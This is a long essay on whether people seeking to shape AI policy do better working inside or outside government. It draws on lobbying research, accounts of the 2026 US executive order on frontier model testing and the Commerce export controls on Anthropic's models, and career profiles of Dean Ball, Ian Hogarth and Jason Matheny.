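*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that when politicians moved to committees that dealt with different subjects, lobbyists connected to them tended to start working on those subjects too. Lobbyists selling only expertise would have had less reason to follow. The paper also found some specialists whom politicians of both parties listened to, but connections earned lobbyists a premium more consistently than expertise did.

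These results seem to conflict with those of Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that the side with more former officials among its lobbyists won only 55% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. One explanation is that both sides hire former officials, whose efforts cancel out. Another is that clients pay for things other than winning, such as early news of a committee's plans. Either way, a lobbyist's fees are a poor measure of their influence on the law.

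### Do the results apply to AI?

Most of these studies covered routine issues, such as student aid and tax letters, where officials weren't facing an emergency. When a subject is new and frightening, legislators may rely more on outside experts, or they may ignore briefings from strangers and ask their own staff. None of the experiments tested what happens in a crisis, although much of the disagreement about working inside or outside government depends on it.

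Newer studies of AI policy mostly describe who pays attention to it and how legislators vote. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared the timing of what the American public and federal policymakers said about AI. When the public talked more about AI, policymakers tended to talk more about it afterward. But the public had no special influence on how much attention policymakers paid to ethics, and it led them only when it discussed AI's economic effects. This offers some support for campaigning to the public first, but the study measured only what policymakers said, not what they did.

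The politics of AI have also changed since researchers collected much of their data. A study of 181 state AI bills has data only through 2022, and in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, one of the study's authors called it already dated. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) traced how state AI policymaking became more partisan after at first appearing bipartisan. The legislators in the 2021 email experiment had probably heard little about AI, but a legislator who received the same email in 2026 may already have voted on an AI bill or be worried about opposition from a super PAC.

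A fellowship programme could come closer to comparing the two routes. If it had more good finalists than places, it could draw lots for the places in government and follow everyone for a few years, including those who ended up at think tanks or companies. This would remove the problem that different kinds of people choose different jobs. But the groups would be small, and one fellow who happened to work on an important bill could change the result. Findings on fellows who started in 2028 might arrive in about 2031.

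## Who acted when the US government made its AI decisions in 2026?

In 2026 the US government made several major AI decisions under pressure, some within days. These decisions offer some evidence about who can influence officials in a crisis, which no experiment has tested. Officials signed every one, as the inside argument predicts. However, a former White House adviser and two technology executives helped stop the first order hours before the president was due to sign it. Very few people inside or outside government had any say, and almost all of them were already powerful.

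Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, some of whom were still fighting over the policy. Signed documents, testimony and interviews are stronger evidence, but they rarely show who persuaded whom.

### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic's new Mythos model worried officials because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were fighting in court. On 17 April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to people briefed on the meeting (Axios, *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). An official had said beforehand that Wiles planned to discuss Mythos with Amodei (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to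 meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

Neither Wiles nor Bessent was an obvious person to lead on AI. Wiles is a political strategist who hadn't usually dealt with AI, and Bessent's Treasury doesn't test AI models. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), which relied mostly on unnamed sources, reports that Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and that Wiles listened to him.

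Wiles revealed little in public. On 6 May she wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI. Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) noted that people were asking at the time whether the administration would screen new models.

### An order cancelled and revived

Fortune (2026) reported that officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which companies could give national security agencies up to 90 days to test their most advanced models before release. Officials briefed the leading AI companies on the text, and at least two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, supported it.

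On 20 May, the White House invited the heads of five companies to watch President Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some guests were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who said that David Sacks had called the president that morning without anybody knowing and "derailed it". Sacks had left his job as White House AI czar earlier in the year to join a council of presidential advisers. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Zuckerberg's company, Meta, was one of the five invited.

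Trump explained on the record that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to risk America's lead over China.

None of the three callers had a full-time government job, which looks like strong evidence against the claim that only insiders can act in a policy window. But Semafor's unnamed sources said the push worked because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office who also disliked regulation.

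The order's supporters recovered in 12 days. An unnamed official told The Daily Beast that the order was only postponed and that a clause or two might change. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes what happened next, again mostly from unnamed sources. Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the proposal. Executives at several of the largest AI companies warned the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were still getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the order that night. Aides drafted the final wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed it that day.

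The signed order cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The only other notable change BGR found in the section on testing was the addition of the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Sacks and the executives therefore won a 12-day delay and cut the government's time with each model by up to 60 days, but most of the text officials had negotiated before 21 May became policy.

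The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the voluntary review. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to qualify. CAISI already had agreements to test companies' models before release, but the order doesn't mention CAISI and includes the head of its parent agency only as someone to consult.

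### The Commerce Department acts alone

The order also said that nothing in its section on model reviews authorised a mandatory licensing system. Ten days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic, from 12 June, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest Mythos and Fable models, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

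On paper, the letter didn't contradict the order, because another clause of the order preserved each agency's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department already had the power to control exports and could use it without another department's consent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. This fits the argument for working inside government very well, since Lutnick's more forceful measure needed one signature, while the order had taken weeks of negotiation and the president changing his mind.

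Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to a copy of his letter described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It is less clear what prompted him to write it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. Axios reported that Amazon took its concerns to Bessent.

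Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the story about Jassy. He testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him, he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Both accounts may be true, since the warning could have prompted the evaluation. Anthropic said the weakness also affected models that had been on the market for months, so the sudden urgency looks more like a response to the warning than to anything new in Fable 5.

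Reversing the decision took 18 days. Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. Chris Fall of CAISI held technical meetings in Washington that week while Lutnick was at the G7 summit in France. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He wrote in his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after the company added more safeguards. Access returned the next day.

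Technical staff probably had more influence in those 18 days than at any other time in the year, because Lutnick had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough and presumably couldn't judge that himself. People who worked in Congress were also inside government, but they had almost no influence. In June 2026, a congressional aide was about as far from the decision as a think tank analyst. The U.S. House of Representatives' letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) raised questions about the decision six days after Lutnick made it, and the hearing with Kessler came after Lutnick had reversed it. At the hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

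### The regulator that stalled

Over the summer, the administration considered a more permanent measure, a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models. Officials circulated a draft order to create it, according to two people who had seen a draft and spoke to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The likely model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision.

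The draft order had stalled by August. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was still debating the idea in early September. Sacks opposed it openly, telling G20 ministers that plenty of laws already applied to AI, but that doesn't show that he stopped the order.

Curi also reported a struggle for influence between the Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios. Commerce has most of the useful powers, including export controls and CAISI. One unnamed source dismissed the White House office as a group of "thinkers". A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters that they were one team. Even so, the events of June suggest that being close to the president mattered less than having a legal power ready to use.

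By then the White House had also finished the framework for the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June, but had not published it. This is another advantage of working inside government, since outside experts can't suggest improvements to a document they can't read.

### A task force and a new czar

Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (17 September 2026). On 29 September, the day of the industry accord, Trump signed an order setting up a task force to make recommendations to him after 120 days of work. A few days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar.

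OPM's director, Scott Kupor, who previously worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is a co-chair of the task force. The June order had given OPM one small job, expanding the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. In January 2026, someone trying to predict which agency would matter most for AI policy would probably not have chosen OPM, which handles federal pensions.

In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Kupor argued on the record that fixed rules could soon become outdated and have unintended consequences, and said that one possible result was dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles are among those who have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are among those wary of it. Clayton's job is to get the two camps to agree.

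Kupor also said he would start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries, and that the task force would stay in touch with AI companies. If the 120 days started with the order, they end on 27 January 2027. That is far too soon for anyone outside government to join the task force's staff, but an outsider with a good proposal and the right contacts could still reach the task force.

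### What happened to CAISI

CAISI's tests became more important to the government in 2026, while the organisation became weaker. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its test results. But by October, top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had gone through the voluntary reviews, which the Commerce Department was managing even though the June order had put other agencies in charge of designing them.

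In October, The Information reported that three senior officials at CAISI, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised the story, but Reuters, which published it, couldn't immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. Anonymous officials gave The Information different explanations for the move. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, while a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

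The Associated Press followed this up on 8 November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former government officials, who withheld their names to protect current staff, said the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think the move could bring more attention and money to the centre, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

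The move brings testers at CAISI closer to the people who make decisions, because their results now go straight to the White House. But the centre no longer publishes those results, so nobody outside will know if the decision-makers ignore them. Someone who cares mainly about informing the public might now do better at an independent testing organisation, while someone who wants to warn the president should probably stay.

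### How many people had a say?

The table separates what officials signed or said publicly from what unnamed sources told reporters.

| Decision | Signed or said on the record | According to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled signing, 21 May | Trump said he disliked parts of the order | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him beforehand |
| Voluntary review, 2 June | Trump signed the order | Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived it |
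| Controls on Anthropic, 12 June | Lutnick signed the letter, and Kessler defended it | Bessent took Amazon's warning |
| Self-regulatory body, stalled by August | Sacks opposed a new regulator | Officials circulated a draft |
| Task force, 29 September | Trump signed the order, and Kupor described the work | Sources gave details of the reviews already under way |
| Moving CAISSI officials, October | No official statement | Kratsios and Cairncross would manage them |

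These accounts name about a dozen officials below the president as having had a part in AI policy. Six worked in White House offices: Wiles, Cairncross, Kratsios, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, the adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind. The last three names come from Axios. Krishnan and Lind were both about to leave in June. The six were 0.3% of about 2,000 White House staff, and the dozen were 0.3% of the roughly 4,000 political appointees in the executive branch.

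Reporters certainly missed people, because they write about officials readers might recognize. But even if they missed nine out of every ten people involved, only 3% of White House staff would have had a real say. The odds are a little better for people who work closely with one of the central figures. If each of the six had five trusted aides, that would add another 30 people, or 1.5% of the staff. A junior employee who joins another White House office probably won't take part in these decisions or hear about them before the public does.

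Junior staff had some influence, though mostly over wording. Someone in government drafted the order that came back almost unchanged in June. In the signed text, the 30 days of government access are counted back from the date when a developer plans to share a model with other "trusted partners". That could be weeks before the model's public release, which is the date WIRED used in describing the order. A drafter who chose that phrase may have gained the government more time than Sacks took away. But no drafter could have made the reviews mandatory, because the president didn't want that.

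CAISI's testers may be in a better position than most junior staff. Kessler pointed to CAISI when members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk from Anthropic's models. CAISI's budget would pay for at most 40 people at $250,000 each, including all costs, so one competent tester is a noticeable part of the organisation. Kessler didn't say what CAISI had found, or whether Lutnick had waited for its findings before he signed.

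The dates also support the view that people who want to influence policy from inside government have to be in place beforehand. Trump signed the order 46 days after Wiles and Bessent met Amodei. If a federal agency had started recruiting an AI specialist on the day of that meeting and taken the average 101 days to hire, the specialist would have started on 27 July. By then the order was eight weeks old, and Lutnick had imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic.

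But being in place early did not guarantee influence. CAISI lost two directors during the year, and Krishnan, one of the architects of the administration's AI agenda, was leaving just as the biggest decisions came up. A newcomer could hardly have planned for the events that gave two other officials influence. Bessent became influential because an AI model frightened the financial sector, and Kupor because the president put him on a task force.

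### Where the options came from

The executives and Sacks influenced decisions at the last minute, but other outsiders had influence much earlier, when officials were still working out what to propose. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had written an article for the website Lawfare calling for a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model before its release. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the May draft contained something similar. Frazier has an obvious interest in noticing the similarity, but he doesn't claim that officials copied the article.

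The draft also had a likely source inside government, since Frazier and Rozenshtein see it largely as an extension of CAISI's existing testing agreements. Officials could easily have come up with a longer and more formal version of those agreements without reading Lawfare. But an article by a former colleague may have reassured them that the idea wouldn't look extreme to the president's supporters.

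A few days before the cancelled signing, a much larger group of outsiders, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president, urged him to make testing mandatory, but the order kept it voluntary. The group could claim to speak for the president's voters, but Sacks had better access to the president. The companies that favoured the order also did better than Bannon's group, perhaps because they asked for something that officials had already drafted.

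In these accounts, no think tank analyst, campaigner or journalist changed a decision in its last few days. People whose calls the president wouldn't take could at most have made officials familiar with an option before they needed it.

### The vaccine programmes of 2020

The people who mattered in the AI decisions mostly came from the top of government or industry, which is not unique to the Trump administration or to AI. Much the same was true of the COVID-19 vaccine programmes, though that crisis had a clearer goal.

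Two serving officials came up with the American programme, Operation Warp Speed, in the spring of 2020. Peter Marks ran the part of the Food and Drug Administration that regulates vaccines, and Robert Kadlec was the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response. They proposed that the government pay companies to start making vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked. This would waste a lot of money on any vaccine that failed, but save months on any that succeeded. The administration announced the programme on 15 May, and the first vaccine received emergency authorisation on 11 December.

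Kadlec's career illustrates the argument for working inside government. As a Senate aide in 2006, he helped write the law that created the post he held in 2020. When the emergency came, he had both the knowledge and a job that let him use it. But by then he had spent many years in and around government, so his example gives little encouragement to someone who expects to have only three years.

Britain put an outsider in charge of its Vaccine Taskforce. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, pushed for the taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2020. In May, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, appointed Kate Bingham to chair it. She was a venture capitalist who had spent about three decades investing in biotechnology companies. She took the job temporarily and without pay, reported directly to Johnson and left at the end of the year. By then the taskforce had secured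 access to seven possible vaccines, and Britain had become the first country to give people the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial.

Bingham had almost no ramp-up, which seriously weakens the claim that nobody can gain authority once a window has opened, since a prime minister can grant it in an afternoon. The US government similarly recruited Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, as Operation Warp Speed's chief scientific adviser. In both countries, serving officials had the idea and then brought in someone from industry to lead the scientific work.

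Governments do this for people who are at the top of their field and known to those in power. Critics of Bingham's appointment noted that her husband was a Treasury minister. Her success also depended on civil servants who knew how to sign contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a respected researcher or executive whom the president asks to run a testing programme after an accident. Someone like that can reasonably stay outside government until asked, but a graduate with a good degree and a blog can't expect to be asked.

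The comparison with AI has limits, because almost everyone in 2020 wanted a vaccine, and the two programmes mainly had to decide how to get one quickly. In May 2026, the president's advisers disagreed about whether the government should review AI models at all. Technical experts are most useful once a government has settled on a goal. Until then, the people the president listens to have the most influence, whether or not they know much about the subject.

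## Can one person use both routes?

Kate Bingham went from venture capital to running Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, and left government within eight months. People who work on AI policy also move back and forth, so the choice of route need not be permanent. But hardly anyone can use both routes at once, and an outsider who wants an influential government job often has to wait for an election, a new office or an official who wants to bring them in.

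### Dean Ball

Ball spent about ten years at policy think tanks, mostly in management. In January 2024 he took a pay cut to start Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI. By his count in *Take Off*, he wrote 75 essays in the 16 months before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025.

Dean Ball never applied for his job in the administration. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said that a week or two after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, he published an essay on what the new administration should do about AI. People about to join the administration contacted him, and he ended up talking to Michael Kratsios, Trump's pick to lead the science office, who offered him a job.

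Arranging the job was harder for Ball than getting the offer. The office has a small budget set by Congress, so it borrows many of its staff from other agencies, universities and nonprofits. Ball waited months for officials to find a suitable arrangement and wasn't sure they would. They then settled on one within a week or two. He packed his desk at his think tank the day he heard and started in government the following Monday.

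Trump had already ordered an AI Action Plan and put the science office in charge of it. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said that he "held the pen" for most of the process. When agencies sent comments that contradicted each other, he decided between them. He also sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, which meant running 20 to 40 separate negotiations at once. The Commerce Department wouldn't have had to reply to an outsider who recommended the same policies. Ball also led the drafting of the executive orders that Trump signed when he launched the plan on 23 July.

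Ball did little of his thinking in office. He wrote the first draft of the plan in about two weeks, and said he had done most of the research before he joined. He wrote that on the first day, a staffer may have 20 or 30 minutes to think about a question from another department, but by the end of the first month has five at most. He advises people to arrive with their ideas nearly finished. So his time as a writer supplied much of what he put in the plan.

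The administration would have published a plan without him, and he had to write one that served the president's aims. His influence was probably greatest on the details. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommended actions and listed many agency responses, including model evaluations, new standards and grants. Agencies might have done some of this without the plan.

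Ball left on 11 August 2025, less than four months after he joined. He explained in *Know Thyself* that he left because he doubted he was the best person to carry out the plan, he thought he could do more for AI policy from outside, and he and his wife were expecting their first child. He also missed having the public criticise his ideas. He told Statecraft that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas.

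Dean Ball returned to a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. He had opposed California's SB 1047 but supported SB 53 by the time Wiblin interviewed him that September. He also co-wrote the Lawfare article whose proposal resembled part of the May 2026 draft order on model testing. In June 2026 he moved again, to lead a new OpenAI team for the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

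### Ian Hogarth

Hogarth got into government much faster. In April 2023 the Financial Times published his essay calling on AI companies to slow the race to "God-like AI" (summarised in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, 2023). On 12 June he became chair of the British government's AI taskforce.

Hogarth's relevant experience went back much further than two months. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies and had co-written an annual report on the field since 2018. The government had also committed the taskforce's initial funding that April, so it needed someone to run the organisation. The essay may have helped him get the job, but there is no evidence that it led the government to create the taskforce.

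As chair, he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised him the authority to make decisions quickly. He said in TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) that he was putting government safety researchers on a similar footing to those at technology companies. The post let him hire people to test companies' models, whereas as an essayist he could only ask the companies to be careful. By May 2026 the institute that grew out of the taskforce was becoming a blueprint for other governments, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

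Hogarth still couldn't make the companies do what he wanted. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the government asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request. Hogarth's priorities also changed in office. His essay had warned about superintelligence, but he told TIME the taskforce would concentrate on nearer risks, such as cyberattacks.

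The job also cost Hogarth money. He worked without pay and gave up his stakes in several AI companies. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the UK government, says he sold his shares in Anthropic and three other companies at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from any later rise. But he kept his job at Plural, the investment fund he co-founded, on the condition that he stay out of its decisions about companies within the taskforce's scope. Keeping that job is as close as any of these cases comes to working inside and outside government at once, though investing isn't the same as trying to influence policy. Ball, by contrast, had to stop publishing his newsletter regularly when he joined the White House.

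The new organisation also gave less famous people influence quickly. The technology minister, Michelle Donelan, recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his PhD in April 2023 to join her department. In *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, Hogarth's team credits him with influencing many of Britain's efforts on AI safety. The researcher who wrote *Reflections on AISI* had been at the institute only a few days when officials asked for help wording the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024.

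### Jason Matheny

Matheny took much longer. In 2009 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, and he directed it from 2015 to 2018. He then founded CSET and joined the Biden White House in March 2021 to work on technology and national security. In July 2022 he left to run RAND, a large research organisation.

At CSET he could choose the questions and hire people to study them. In the White House, he and his former colleagues could give the answers to the officials who decided policy. But he left three months before the government published the chip controls that some of those colleagues had worked on. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan stayed, so the work didn't depend on any one person remaining in government.

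| Person | Work outside government | Government post | Time between them | Earlier experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Newsletter, January 2024 | White House, April 2025 | 15 months | About 10 years at think tanks |
| Hogarth | Essay, April 2023 | Taskforce chair, June 2023 | 2 months | Years of investing in AI |
| Matheny | CSET, January 2019 | White House, March 2021 | 26 months | 9 years in government |

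These people are well known because their moves worked. Nobody has counted the writers who published advice for Trump after the 2024 election and never heard from his team, so the table doesn't show anyone's chances of success. The host of The Cognitive Revolution said Ball proves that a newcomer to AI can reach the highest levels of influence in as little as a year. Ball did rise that quickly after entering AI, but he already knew how think tanks and policy worked.

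### What makes a move possible

Ball, Hogarth and Rajkumar each had a senior sponsor who wanted them. A sponsor can find money, make an exception or keep pressing the personnel office about delays. Sponsorship is hard to arrange from outside, but publishing can help by letting a possible sponsor see how someone thinks. Brundage recommends publishing often and informally, partly because it brings feedback sooner.

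Political fit matters too, especially in the White House. Ball told Statecraft that the personnel office asked him questions to test his loyalty and whether he could predict Trump's position on an issue he and Trump had never discussed. He said every administration asks about loyalty. He would have published much the same essay if Kamala Harris had won, but he expected less of it to become policy in that case. His criticism of SB 1047 presumably didn't hurt him with Trump's team, and a prominent supporter of the bill might never have been approached.

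New or shrinking offices create openings. Hogarth's taskforce had no established staff guarding their responsibilities. When Marco Rubio cut and reorganised the National Security Council in late May 2025, much of its AI work passed to Ball by default. The science office where he worked had only 25 or 30 people when he left, compared with the roughly 150 he had heard it had under Biden.

Experience at an AI company can also help. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team, joined the British institute in October 2023, and later became the prime minister's AI adviser. The AI Security Institute now lists her as its vice-chair.

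### What gets in the way

Citizenship is the hardest obstacle to get around. Most US civil service jobs are open only to citizens, and so are security clearances. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years to apply for citizenship, which is too long when time is short. For many foreign researchers, the realistic choice is between an American think tank and their own government.

Federal campaigns have to publicly name anyone who gives them more than $200, so a personnel office can look up an applicant's donations in minutes. 80,000 Hours still thinks that donating can often be worth it. Publicly attacking a president's AI policy can also rule out a job in that administration, even though it may win an outside analyst more readers and interviews.

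People can also face opposition because of the groups they are associated with. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some staff at NIST had threatened to resign because Paul Christiano, a researcher with ties to the movement, was expected to be appointed to the new US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department appointed him the next month anyway.

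The same ties would probably be a bigger obstacle under Trump. After the Biden administration ended, Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic. David Sacks has publicly complained that the company hired Biden officials. Someone who makes that move may have to wait for another president before returning to government.

### The argument over privately funded fellows

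Fellowships let people try government without giving up their outside career, but the source of their funding can be controversial. After *Politico* reported in October 2023 on the Horizon fellows, whose program Open Philanthropy funded, critics feared that Congress would focus on hypothetical catastrophes and neglect harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some also suspected that strict rules on powerful models would benefit the leading companies, a few of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

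Horizon replied that it didn't tell fellows what to think. But it chooses them, which gives it some influence over the offices they join.

In December 2023 *Politico* reported that technology companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, had also helped fund AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in the Senate. Stopping one safety foundation's money would therefore have left Congress relying more on the companies it was considering regulating. Congress could pay for more experts itself, as it did through the Office of Technology Assessment until closing it in 1995.

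There is little sign that the criticism changed how the fellowships work. Horizon still pays its fellows while they work in government, and it expanded in 2026. Some offices may have become more careful about whom they accept, but that would be hard to see from outside. Applicants can still expect a future employer to ask who paid their salary.

### The openings of 2027 and 2029

The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The Democrats' midterm victories, which Rowe (2026) described as sweeping in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, will change who can get a job there. In the House, the majority party usually gets about two-thirds of the staff on each committee, so when control changes hands, the new majority's share roughly doubles and the other party's roughly halves.

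AI specialists who are willing to work for Democrats will benefit most. Republican specialists will find it harder to get hired, because they will be competing with committee staff who have lost their jobs. Outsiders will also have an opportunity, because new committee chairs will be looking for witnesses and for bills to introduce. On either route, people who already have something to show an office will have the advantage.

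The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. Someone who followed Ball's timetable would publish their advice in November 2028 and start work in April 2029, 28 months after December 2026. They would have nearly two years before the election to build a reputation, whereas Ball had about ten months, but a party unlikely to hire them might win. They would be wise to start meeting people before November, because campaigns usually begin planning their transitions months before the vote.

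The earlier model can estimate the value of such a plan. Suppose someone starts working outside government in December 2026, becomes useful after 6 months and produces 1 unit a month until April 2029. They then move to a government job, spend 2 months settling in, and produce 3 units a month after that. The other columns use the same assumptions as before.

| Horizon (months) | Outside only | Inside only | Outside, then inside |
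|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 36 | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| 48 | 42 | 72 | 76 |
| 60 | 54 | 108 | 112 |

Switching looks best over three years or more, but only because the table assumes the person will get the government job. Two months is also very little time to settle in, though Ball managed it. The plan's main strength is that someone who never gets the job can keep working outside and still earn the 42 units in the four-year row. Over two years, the government job comes too late to make a difference.

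Keeping the second route open can also make someone less effective in the meantime. They may soften their criticism, turn down a controversial grant or stay out of a campaign. Suppose this caution reduces their outside influence until April 2029 by a quarter, or 5.5 units, and that they would have no chance of the government job without it. With a four-year horizon, caution is worthwhile if it gives them at least a 16% chance of getting the job. With a three-year horizon, the chance has to be at least 55%, because they would have little time left to make use of the job.
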